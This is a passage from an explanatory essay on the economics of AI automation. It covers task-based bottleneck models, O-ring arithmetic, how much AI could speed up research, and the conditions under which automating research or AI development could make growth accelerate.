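| Cognitive work (1/3) | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

If σ = 1/2 and no workers move, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's limit with the cost share in place of the time share. The same limit appears when σ is close to zero and everyone moves. The second case is closer to Amdahl's computer, which uses the time it saves on the remaining stages. An economist who quotes 1/(1 − s) for a whole economy may therefore be assuming either that production is rigid and workers move, or that production is more flexible and workers stay idle.

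The true gain probably lies between the columns. Few displaced lawyers would stay idle for decades, but they can't become electricians overnight, and twice as many electricians would still have to share the same vans and tools. Charles Jones co-wrote both the static formula and the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than without AI. That is more than the formula gives at σ = 0.3 for making all cognitive work free. The scenarios set σ at 0.5, let displaced workers find other jobs and let investors add capital. Changing jobs still takes time, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

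The last row of the table shows how much output depends on the final few tasks. If people must always do 5% of tasks, output stays finite however good the machines become, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at that 5%. A later section covers Jones and Tonetti's simulations, whose results depend on whether such tasks exist.

### When one failure spoils the product

In Michael Kremer's O-ring model, a weak link is a task done badly rather than an input in short supply. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which can stand for the chance that nothing goes wrong, and the product's value depends on all the qualities multiplied together. If a product takes ten tasks and workers do each one at 0.9, it is worth about 35% of a perfect product. Making one task perfect raises the product's value by 11%. Making nine perfect raises it to 90% of a perfect product, about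 2.6 times the starting value, and the last task then accounts for all the remaining loss.

Improving one task adds more value when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.04 to the value of the product if the other nine are at 0.9, but 0.09 if they are at 0.99. If a cheap machine does one task at 0.8 where a worker managed 0.9, the product loses 11% of its value, which may well exceed the wages saved.

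Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb added automation to this model. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker spends longer on the rest and does them better. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task and does it equally well, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and the value of the product rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Even a machine that does the task only half as well as the worker did raises the value by almost a fifth, though a firm that compared the two on that task alone would reject the machine.

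If machines take over two of the four tasks, the value quadruples. If they take over all four at the old quality, the value returns to its original level, because no worker is left to do any task better. These gains depend on how much extra time improves the work. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating two tasks doubles the value instead of quadrupling it. For a task that is already close to perfect, extra time improves quality very little.

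Jones uses radiologists to make a similar point about wages. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them, but there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating three quarters of a job's tasks can make the remaining quarter more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving a taxi. Radiologists are only one example, and growing demand for scans could also have raised their pay.

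The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, and AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain" without a person in between. A firm may then give AI a step that a person would do better, because stopping the chain for that step has its own cost. Gains in this model don't rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. O-ring arithmetic gives a sense of why. Raising each step's success rate from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of a ten-step chain from 35% to 90%, so a small improvement at each step can make a whole chain worth automating.

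### Is the economy a graph or a pipeline?

All these calculations start from today's tasks and ways of combining them. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a LessWrong essay by a manufacturing engineer, argues that this is a mistake. It responds to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* and other writing that limits the gain from automating a share x of the economy to a factor of 1/(1 − x). The essay objects that this limit assumes every sector has to grow in proportion, when tenfold growth in one sector doesn't require ten times as many lawsuits. During the industrial revolution, economies shifted from mostly growing food to mostly making goods, and farm machinery freed workers for factories.

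Econlib's *The Supply Web* argues that "supply chain" is a bad metaphor for a tangled web in which nearly every firm connects to every other. Economists would agree that production is a web. Hulten's theorem already holds for a web of any shape, and in the CES formula sectors have to grow in proportion only when σ is zero. The essay's stronger point is that a cheap input can make it worthwhile to produce something in a different way that avoids the old bottleneck.

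The discussion below the essay gives examples of designs that avoid work robots do badly. Robots struggle with floppy materials, so people still install the bundles of flexible wires in cars. Makers of electric cars avoid some of that work by using stamped metal conductors, which machines can stack and bolt. Refrigerator factories avoid handling sheets of foam by creating the foam inside the cavity it has to fill. Suppose a new design needs three times as much copper but only a tenth of the hand assembly. No firm uses it while copper is expensive, but if machines make copper almost free, every firm switches to it, and the same assembly workers can make ten times as many products. Each design has a σ near zero, but an economy that can switch between designs behaves as if σ were higher.

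The gain from switching to production designs that use more of the cheap input depends on how many such designs exist. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, from past data already include some of this switching, but they come from years of modest price changes and may miss designs that become worthwhile only when an input is a thousand times cheaper.

The essay also describes a nearly self-contained core of automated mines and factories that makes most of its own machines. Such a core could grow even if hospitals and housing lagged behind, but the few things it bought from outside, such as semiconductors, could still limit its output. For example, if the rest of the economy can supply $1 billion of chips a year and each dollar of the core's output requires 10 cents of chips, the core can't produce more than $10 billion a year. Cutting the requirement to 1 cent raises the limit to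 $100 billion. The limit goes away only if the core makes its own chips or the supply of chips grows as fast as the core does.

One respondent argues that a core like this would have to be enormous, because almost every product depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples within about three steps of its supply chain. A core that made all of them at competitive prices would be as large as the economy of a big country and would contain most sectors, so Amdahl's law would apply fairly well inside it. The essay's author answers that the core could be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The author accepts that the limit of 1/(1 − x) holds at first, but thinks it stops holding once AI is good enough at engineering for the core to supply itself. They disagree mainly about how many products the smallest self-sufficient core needs, which neither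 has counted.

Even a fast-growing core raises national output only in proportion to its share of spending. If it sells mostly to consumers, its prices fall and its share shrinks, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If its owners keep spending their income on more mines and factories, that investment can keep its share from shrinking, and the core then adds much more to growth.

Bayesian Investor also questions the fixed list of tasks, but on different grounds. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI and robots will outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth needs, and that the others won't hold growth back. This resembles Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work.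 On this view, σ no longer matters much, because human labour is no longer the scarce input. The forecast depends heavily on robots, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work. Bayesian Investor still expects bottlenecks after 2030, but in inputs such as energy. Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI can't create.

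## How much does research speed up when machines take over part of it?

Research also consists of tasks that need one another, from choosing a question to designing a test, running it and analysing the results. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the CES formula to calculate how much faster research goes when machines do some of these tasks. (This is not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti, though both worked on the task model with Philippe Aghion.)

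In the model, a research team has a fixed budget and a goal, such as a better solar cell or longer lives for heart patients. It divides the budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. People can do every task, but machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do only some. The team uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person.

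The speed-up depends on the automated share of tasks, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with θ, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ in the CES formula. In most of the examples, θ is −1, which means σ = 1/2. A later section covers the evidence for that value.

### Better machines for the same tasks

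Suppose machines become k times as productive at the tasks they already do, and let s be their share of the research budget. At σ = 1/2, the model gives:

speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − s + s/√k))²

For other values of σ, the power 1 − σ replaces the square root, and the power 1/(1 − σ) replaces the square.

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually sets s at one third. If machines improve by 1%, research then speeds up by about a third of 1%, in line with Hulten's rule. The table shows the effect of much larger improvements.

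| Machines become | Speed-up if no money moves | Speed-up if money moves | Speed-up if money moves but only half the machine tasks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times better | 1.43 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| 100 times better | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.38 |
| infinitely better | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.44 |

If a research team keeps the same split of spending between machines and people, the speedup follows Amdahl's law, with the cost share in place of the time share. In the model, research speeds up more than that because the team can spend less on machines and hire more people. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people, and its machines become 100 times better. Its best choice is to cut spending on machines to about $140,000, which still buys 14 times as much machine work as before. The remaining $2.86 million pays for 1.43 times as many people. Research then goes 2.04 times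 as fast, compared with 1.49 times if the laboratory had kept the original split.

When machine work becomes free, the whole $3 million can go to people, so the laboratory hires 1.5 times as many. This raises the limit from Amdahl's 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general, reallocation multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − s), as it did for the whole economy in the previous section. With reallocation, the limit would be 1.5 if σ were close to zero, 1.8 at σ = 0.3 and 3.4 at σ = 2/3.

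The last column is probably more realistic for AI. A third of the budget goes to things other than wages. Much of that pays for buildings, materials and instruments, and better software can't replace a particle accelerator. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress is only 1.44 times as fast. The tasks AI doesn't do pull down the average productivity of machines as a group. If half of the machine tasks become 100 times as productive, machines as a group become only 3.3 times as productive, whereas the ordinary average would be about 50.

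Growth 1.44 times as fast would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones notes that American living standards have risen enormously since 1870 with TFP growing by about 1.8% a year. At 1.44 times that rate, or 2.6% a year, living standards would rise nearly 50-fold over the next 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate. But the formula gives only the initial speed-up. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the growth rate will gradually fall again.

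### When machines take over more tasks

Automation also lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. To show how much this helps, Jones starts with machines doing half of all research tasks for a third of the budget. If σ = 1/2, machines must then do four times as much work per dollar as people would at the same tasks. In the next table, machines take over some of the tasks people still do and get better at all their tasks, including the new ones.

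| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

With infinitely good machines, the speed-up depends only on the share of the original budget that went to the tasks people still do. It equals 1 divided by that share, squared. Human tasks originally took two thirds of the budget. If machines take over 25% of them, the remaining human tasks account for half of the original budget, and the speed-up is 2², or 4. If machines take over 90%, the remaining share is one fifteenth, and the speed-up is 15², or 225. One factor of 15 is Amdahl's limit, and the other comes from reallocating the whole budget to tasks that used to get a fifteenth of it.

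The figure of 225 assumes machines with unlimited ability. If machines do 90% of human tasks and are 100 times better, research goes 59 times as fast. If they take over every human task without getting any better, research goes only 2.25 times as fast, and that gain exists only because they already do more work per dollar than people. If they did only slightly more work per dollar, replacing everyone with them would save almost nothing.

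Some forecasters define "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Growth rose roughly 10 to 20 times in that period, so Jones takes a tenfold rise in the rate of progress as the threshold. At σ = 1/2, machines must take over about 53% of human research tasks to reach it, however good they are. The same calculation gives about 30% at σ = 2/3 and 70% at σ = 0.3. With σ = 1/2, machines that take over just more than 53% of the tasks must be extraordinarily good, but the requirement falls quickly as they take over more. They need to be about 100 times better than today's machines if they take over 60% of human tasks, and only about 10 times better if they take over 80%.

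Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the model, these AIs can't speed up research tenfold if more than about half of the tasks people now do have to happen outside the data centre. However, this conclusion depends on a given list of tasks and value of σ. The AIs might find ways to do research without some of the slow tasks, just as better simulations can replace experiments.

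### Thinking and experiment

The share of research AI can take over varies widely between fields. Jones contrasts fields that are nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, with fields where experiments are a large part of the work, such as drug development and particle physics. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at everything except tasks that take 5% of the budget in one field and 60% in another. At σ = 1/2, research speeds up by a factor of 400 in the first field and 2.8 in the second.

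AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of a huge advance on one task. Knowing a protein's shape can help a team choose a target for a cancer drug. The team still has to find a compound that acts on the protein without doing too much harm, then test it in cells, animals and people. GNoME, another DeepMind program, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, according to Benjamin Jones (2026) in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. But researchers still have to make and test a material before they can build a better battery from it.

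Some fields are hard to classify. In the talk, Jones lists the development of machine-learning algorithms among the fields where AI may have its biggest effects, because all the work happens on computers. But this research also depends on expensive experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training AI models. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model.

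If AI did all of the researchers' work for free and the other two thirds of the cost stayed the same, research would speed up at most 2.25 times at σ = 1/2. That is far less than the model would give for a field that is nearly all thinking. The limit depends heavily on σ, which measures how well researchers and experimental computing can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe attempts to measure it as inconclusive. If good researchers can make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments, the limit could be much higher or disappear.

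In biomedical research, some of the slowest steps cost very little. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the real bottlenecks are physical, institutional and human, and points out that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months. A model based on budgets gives this delay little weight, because waiting costs little money. But when each project builds on the last, a year's wait before every grant slows the whole field.

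### The double bottleneck

Even if progress in one field speeds up tenfold, the whole economy may grow only slightly faster. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". Slow tasks limit progress within each field, and slow fields limit how much the economy gains from the fast ones, through Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose half of the economy depends on research that AI speeds up tenfold, so that productivity there grows by 20% a year instead of 2%, while the other half stays at 2%. Average productivity growth jumps to 11% at first. But if σ = 1/2 between the two halves and workers can move freely, average growth falls to about 7.5% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 3.5% after thirty, even though research in the fast half is still ten times as fast as before.

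Health has the same structure, since a person needs every vital organ to work. A cure for heart disease would save many people, but they would still be at risk of cancer, dementia and diabetes. Research has to make progress on most major diseases to extend lives greatly.

Bottlenecks can also appear inside a single technology. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can help improve. If the system's total computing cost is the sum of the two algorithms' costs, the improvement causes a "growth spurt" that ends once the other algorithm accounts for nearly all the cost. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

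The double bottleneck would be weaker if AI sped up the slow parts of the economy most. In the talk, Jones suggests that AI may suit services better than earlier machines did, because so much of the work is cognitive. Advances in one field can also help researchers in another, and higher output can pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. This result depends on long-run feedback.

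### How many researchers can work at once?

Benjamin Jones assumes in his model that doubling the research budget doubles the rate of progress. Proportional growth is a reasonable starting assumption for most goods, because a second factory can make the same cars as the first. It is less reasonable for research, because a second team that makes the same discoveries as the first adds almost nothing.

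Many growth models allow for this duplication by assuming that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this correction in a model of AI research. The correction matters most for the largest gains. If ten times as much effort makes progress only five times as fast, then 2.25 times as much effort makes it about 1.8 times as fast, but 225 times as much makes it only about 44 times as fast.

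Duplication can be useful when nobody knows which approach will work. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) studied this problem for the US Air Force. It was part of a research project that had concluded that running several efforts side by side may be most efficient in the early stages of development, when each is still cheap. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance. Suppose each approach has an independent 20% chance of success. Trying ten at once gives an 89% chance that at least one works, and trying another ninety can raise that by at most 11 percentage points.

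In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds it implausible that a large enough team could make progress as fast as it liked, which these diminishing returns would still allow. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds because they learn from each test what to try next. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more of the tests in parallel, so the limit depends on their tools.

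An AI training run contains long sequences of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once, because storing every version of a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

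Researchers also have to coordinate. A million AI researchers would need to make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects this to be easier for AI systems than for people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know and share code and records immediately. That could greatly raise the number who can usefully work together, but there would still be some limit.

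Copies of the same AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example with ten approaches, if all ten teams overlook the same thing, the chance of success could stay close to 20%. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones, but today's systems are much less varied.

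Nobody yet knows how tight these limits are. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would show when extra agents start to repeat one another's work and how much improved coordination tools help.

### What the model leaves out

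Reallocation works in the model partly because prices are fixed, so a team can hire as many people as it can afford at the current wage. Jones considers fixed prices a reasonable starting assumption because research makes up only about 3% of the economy. The assumption is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory tries to hire 1.5 times as many researchers at once, wages will rise long before universities can train more. If the total number of researchers can't change, all the limits for infinitely good machines in the last table fall by a third. The limit of 2.25 becomes 1.5, which is Amdahl's limit, and the limit of 225 becomes 150.

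The model also assumes that researchers are equally good at every task, so a programmer whose work AI has taken over can move straight into a laboratory. If researchers had to retrain first, the gains would be even smaller, at least for some years.

Tadepalli uses almost the same task model but gives the AI developer a fixed stock of computers instead of a fixed price for machine work, so automating more tasks spreads the same computers over more work. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 300. At σ = 1/2, its research goes three times as fast as it would with people alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and four times as fast when AI can do three quarters. Automating the remaining tasks adds nothing, because the company already gets the full work of 400 researchers. With unlimited computing power, research would go 16 times as fast when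 AI can do three quarters of the tasks. A model with a fixed price for machine work may therefore overstate how much automation can do quickly in a field that is short of chips.

The model also has a fixed list of tasks, but new tools often create new work for people. Jones reports an example from the economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper. Computers have transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research tasks. Some of the new work may be checking for errors, since a few errors can ruin a whole project, just as a few faulty parts can ruin a rocket.

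Suppose AI becomes infinitely good and takes over half of human research tasks, but people must then do new checking work equal to a quarter of their old tasks. Human work falls by a quarter instead of half, and the limit on the speedup is 4 instead of 9. New human tasks don't always mean slower progress. Physicists took on some new tasks because computers had made more ambitious experiments possible.

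AI might also change what researchers choose to work on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) builds on Benjamin Jones's approach but lets firms choose between small improvements and riskier attempts to combine distant ideas. AI makes the risky attempts easier, but it also helps rivals, so a successful firm has less time to profit before someone replaces its product. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first tasks, then more cautious as it takes over most of them. Innovations could therefore arrive much faster but be less significant on average.

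This is a theoretical result, and it assumes σ = 1 between research tasks, so bottlenecks are weaker than in most of the examples above. The evidence on how AI affects the choice of topics is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive even without it. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research on AlphaFold that suggests the opposite effect on topics. After AlphaFold 2 came out, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structures were already known.

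## When does automating research lead to accelerating growth?

Growth accelerates when the extra output from faster research funds enough further research to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The supply of researchers normally limits this loop, because a richer economy can add machines faster than it can add researchers. If machines can do research, this limit weakens and may disappear. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) works out when automating research leads to explosive growth, and several later models build on its model.

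Growth explosions can be of two types. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a Type II result means that growth would keep getting faster until something the model leaves out limited it.

### When machines do all the research

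In the idea production function, technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to S ÷ A^β, where S is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The argument for an explosion replaces human researchers with machines (constants and wear on the machines are left out):

1. Machines do every research task, so research effort is the stock of machines, K. Technology grows at the rate K ÷ A^β.
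2. A fixed number of workers, L, make all the goods, and better technology makes them more productive. Output is A × L.
3. The economy invests a fraction i of its output in new machines, so K grows at the rate i × A × L ÷ K.
4. Multiply the two growth rates. K cancels, which leaves i × L × A^(1−β).

If β is below 1, this product rises as technology advances, so the two growth rates can't both stay constant. Aghion and colleagues show that both rise fast enough for output to become infinite in finite time. If β is above 1, the product falls and growth slows, even though research no longer needs people.

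For example, suppose technology and the stock of machines both double. Research effort doubles too. If β is 1/2, ideas are now 1.4 times as hard to find, so technology grows 1.4 times as fast as before. If β is 3, ideas are eight times as hard to find, and growth falls to a quarter of its old rate. With β at 1/2 and growth starting at 2% a year, the first doubling of technology takes 29 years, the next 21 and the one after that 15, and the times keep shrinking so that an infinite number of doublings fits into a century.

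Jones and Tonetti set β to 3, based on published estimates. At that value, automating research alone doesn't cause an explosion in this model, because people still make all the goods.

The answer changes if production is automated too, because output is then A × K. Machines build more machines, and their stock grows at the rate i × A without more workers. If machines also do all the research, growth explodes at any value of β. If people still do the research and make discoveries at the old steady rate, growth still accelerates, but only as a Type I explosion.

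### What a human remainder does

Suppose machines can do 90% of research tasks and people must always do the other 10%. At σ = 1/2, an unlimited supply of machines makes each researcher as productive as 100 researchers without machines, but this gain happens only once. Technology's growth rate is now proportional to 100 × S ÷ A^β, so research effort again depends on the number of people, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, technology ends up 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been, or about 22 times if people keep only 1% of the tasks. In both cases, growth then returns to its old rate.

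The result is different if the human share keeps shrinking, say by 2% every year, so that a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. Effective research effort then grows by 2% ÷ (1 − σ) a year, or 4% at σ = 1/2. With β at 3, that supports technological growth of about 1.3% a year for as long as the automation continues. This is a growth effect, but growth stays steady because automation proceeds at a fixed pace. Growth accelerates only if automation speeds up as technology advances.

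All of this assumes that σ is below 1. If σ equals 1, growth explodes once machines do a large enough share of the tasks, even if people still do some. That share must exceed a third in both production and research when β is 1/2, and three quarters when β is 3. If σ is above 1, research doesn't need people, and accumulating capital can make growth explode without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

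Inputs other than human labor could also hold back research and production. If energy is essential, it can slow down an economy even when machines do everything. Computers do about 100 billion times as many calculations per second as they did in the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Good ideas may also run out. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and point out that AI might be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond".

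Incentives could also hold research back. If the automated part of research becomes so fast that rivals can replace each new product almost immediately, firms may stop paying for the human research that inventions still need. Growth could then slow or even end.

### Three futures for the last human tasks

Jones and Tonetti combine these forces in one model. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to more ideas and more automation. What happens in the long run depends on the last few human tasks:

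| Last human tasks | Share of income that goes to capital | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| People always do some tasks (3% in the simulations) | Falls to zero | Slows to about 0.5% a year |
| Machines do every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |

If people always keep some tasks, growth eventually falls below today's rate, to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year for that rate by introspection, though that figure fits the low values in their historical data.

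Their baseline is the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number called Φ (phi). A 1% rise in total output pays for more research and machines, which eventually raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the one before, and the economy settles at a steady rate:

growth of output per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

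If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that shows where Φ comes from:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

The automation rate is the percentage by which the human share of tasks falls each year. In their estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the human share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, Φ is about 0.98, or 0.95 by the exact formula.

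With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year. But a Φ of 0.8 would imply 4%, 0.9 would imply 9%, and 1 or more would imply explosive growth. We can't tell from the data which of these values is right. Jones and Tonetti estimated the automated shares by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each year, and in their January 2026 draft they call this the key "weak link" in their results.

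### How quickly growth accelerates

The forecasts for the next few decades are less sensitive to Φ, because the feedback takes a long time to build up. In the March 2026 draft, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. Whether people will always keep some tasks hardly matters for the next 75 years, because the three futures look the same until the last tasks become important.

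The March draft also simulates an economy in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Machines' advantage over people then grows by 9.5% a year instead of 3.6%, and Φ is 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The simulation begins in 2020, with growth already about twice as fast as it has been in the United States. An economy that began to behave this way only now would reach each stage several years later than the simulation's dates.

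The numbers have also changed between versions:

| Version (2026) | σ | Φ if past patterns continue | Extra income per person in 2060 if past patterns continue | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 0.5 | 1.40 | 19% | not simulated |
| March draft | 0.3 | 0.95 | 13% | 9.6% |
| May slides | not stated | not stated | 15% | 13.0% |

The May figures come from a talk by Charles Jones. Between January and March, the long-run result for an economy that follows past patterns changed from an explosion to very fast but steady growth. The forecast for 2060 changed much less. In the January draft, the explosion was so slow that, by a rough formula, income would take 178 years to become infinite. The slow start is therefore more robust than either long-run outcome, at least if automation follows its past pattern.

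The January draft also tests a modest departure from that pattern, a one-time 25% rise in research productivity on top of the automation already in the model. Income per person in 2040 is then 22% above its old trend, instead of 4%.

### When automation outruns the bottleneck

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. To see why, suppose β is 1, so each doubling of technology makes ideas twice as hard to find, and machines are plentiful, so human tasks limit research.

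If each doubling of technology halves the share of research tasks that people must do, each researcher can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. At σ = 1/2, this raises the limit on research effort fourfold. If the doubling also makes ideas twice as hard to find, four times the effort makes technology grow twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes less time and halves the human share again, so growth explodes even though people always have some tasks left to do.

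If σ = 1/2 and each doubling of technology reduces the human share by 20%, the limit on research effort rises by a factor of about 1.6. Growth slows because this isn't enough to offset ideas becoming twice as hard to find. To break even, each doubling must reduce the human share by 29% at σ = 1/2 and by 38% at σ = 0.3. Explosive growth is therefore still possible with stronger bottlenecks, but it requires faster automation.

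Tadepalli writes a general version of this condition for AI research:

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Here μ is the percentage by which the human share falls when technology improves by 1%, and λ accounts for duplicated work, with λ equal to 1 if there is none. More duplication lowers λ, and automation then has to spread faster.

The framework of Davidson and colleagues covers many kinds of research and investment at once. Cunningham and colleagues express its condition for accelerating growth using a table. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock, such as software knowledge or chips, rise when another stock grows by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

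Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in that field by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough to sustain one. A forecast that looks at one industry at a time could miss accelerating growth that arises from several industries together. However, a bottleneck in one field can also weaken the feedback loops that pass through the others.

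### AI that improves AI

AI research is a special case because better AI models, unlike better batteries, can help design their successors. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would certainly cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve.

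They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI keeps improving faster and faster without any growth in the number of researchers, the amount of computing power or other outside inputs. In their main model, this happens if three responses multiply to more than 1:

- how much algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve by 1%
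- how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient

For example, if the responses are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.9. A breakthrough would lead to further progress, but each round would be smaller than the last. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 1.2 rose to 1.4, the product would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. By this rough estimate, the loop is about 60% as strong as required.

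If a loop of that strength stayed constant, progress would in the long run be about 2.5 times as fast as the same growth in researchers and computing power would produce without it. But progress would slow down if those outside inputs stopped growing. Faster research at an AI company, which a later section examines, therefore does not prove that an explosion has begun.

#### Labour, computing power and data

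The loop could also weaken as AI improves, because AI research needs several inputs that may be complements. Human labour would become a bottleneck if AI agents could write and test code but lacked the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments. Extra agents would then produce results that people had no time to evaluate.

AI companies need computing power to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the final models, and it can run short for any of these uses. Algorithms have improved while computing power was growing quickly, so past progress doesn't show what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. High-quality data could run short too, although some researchers argue that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data.

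Money can relieve some of these shortages. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. This loop already operates at the level of a single company. It is slower than a software-only loop because factories and power stations take years to build, but it could support an acceleration that software alone couldn't.

#### A coin toss, with conditions

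Tadepalli finds that AI research can take off with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people only if both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI does with each unit of computing power) improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks eventually become the bottleneck, while improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks.

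For each of them, Tadepalli estimates a return, which has to be above 1 for an explosion:

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
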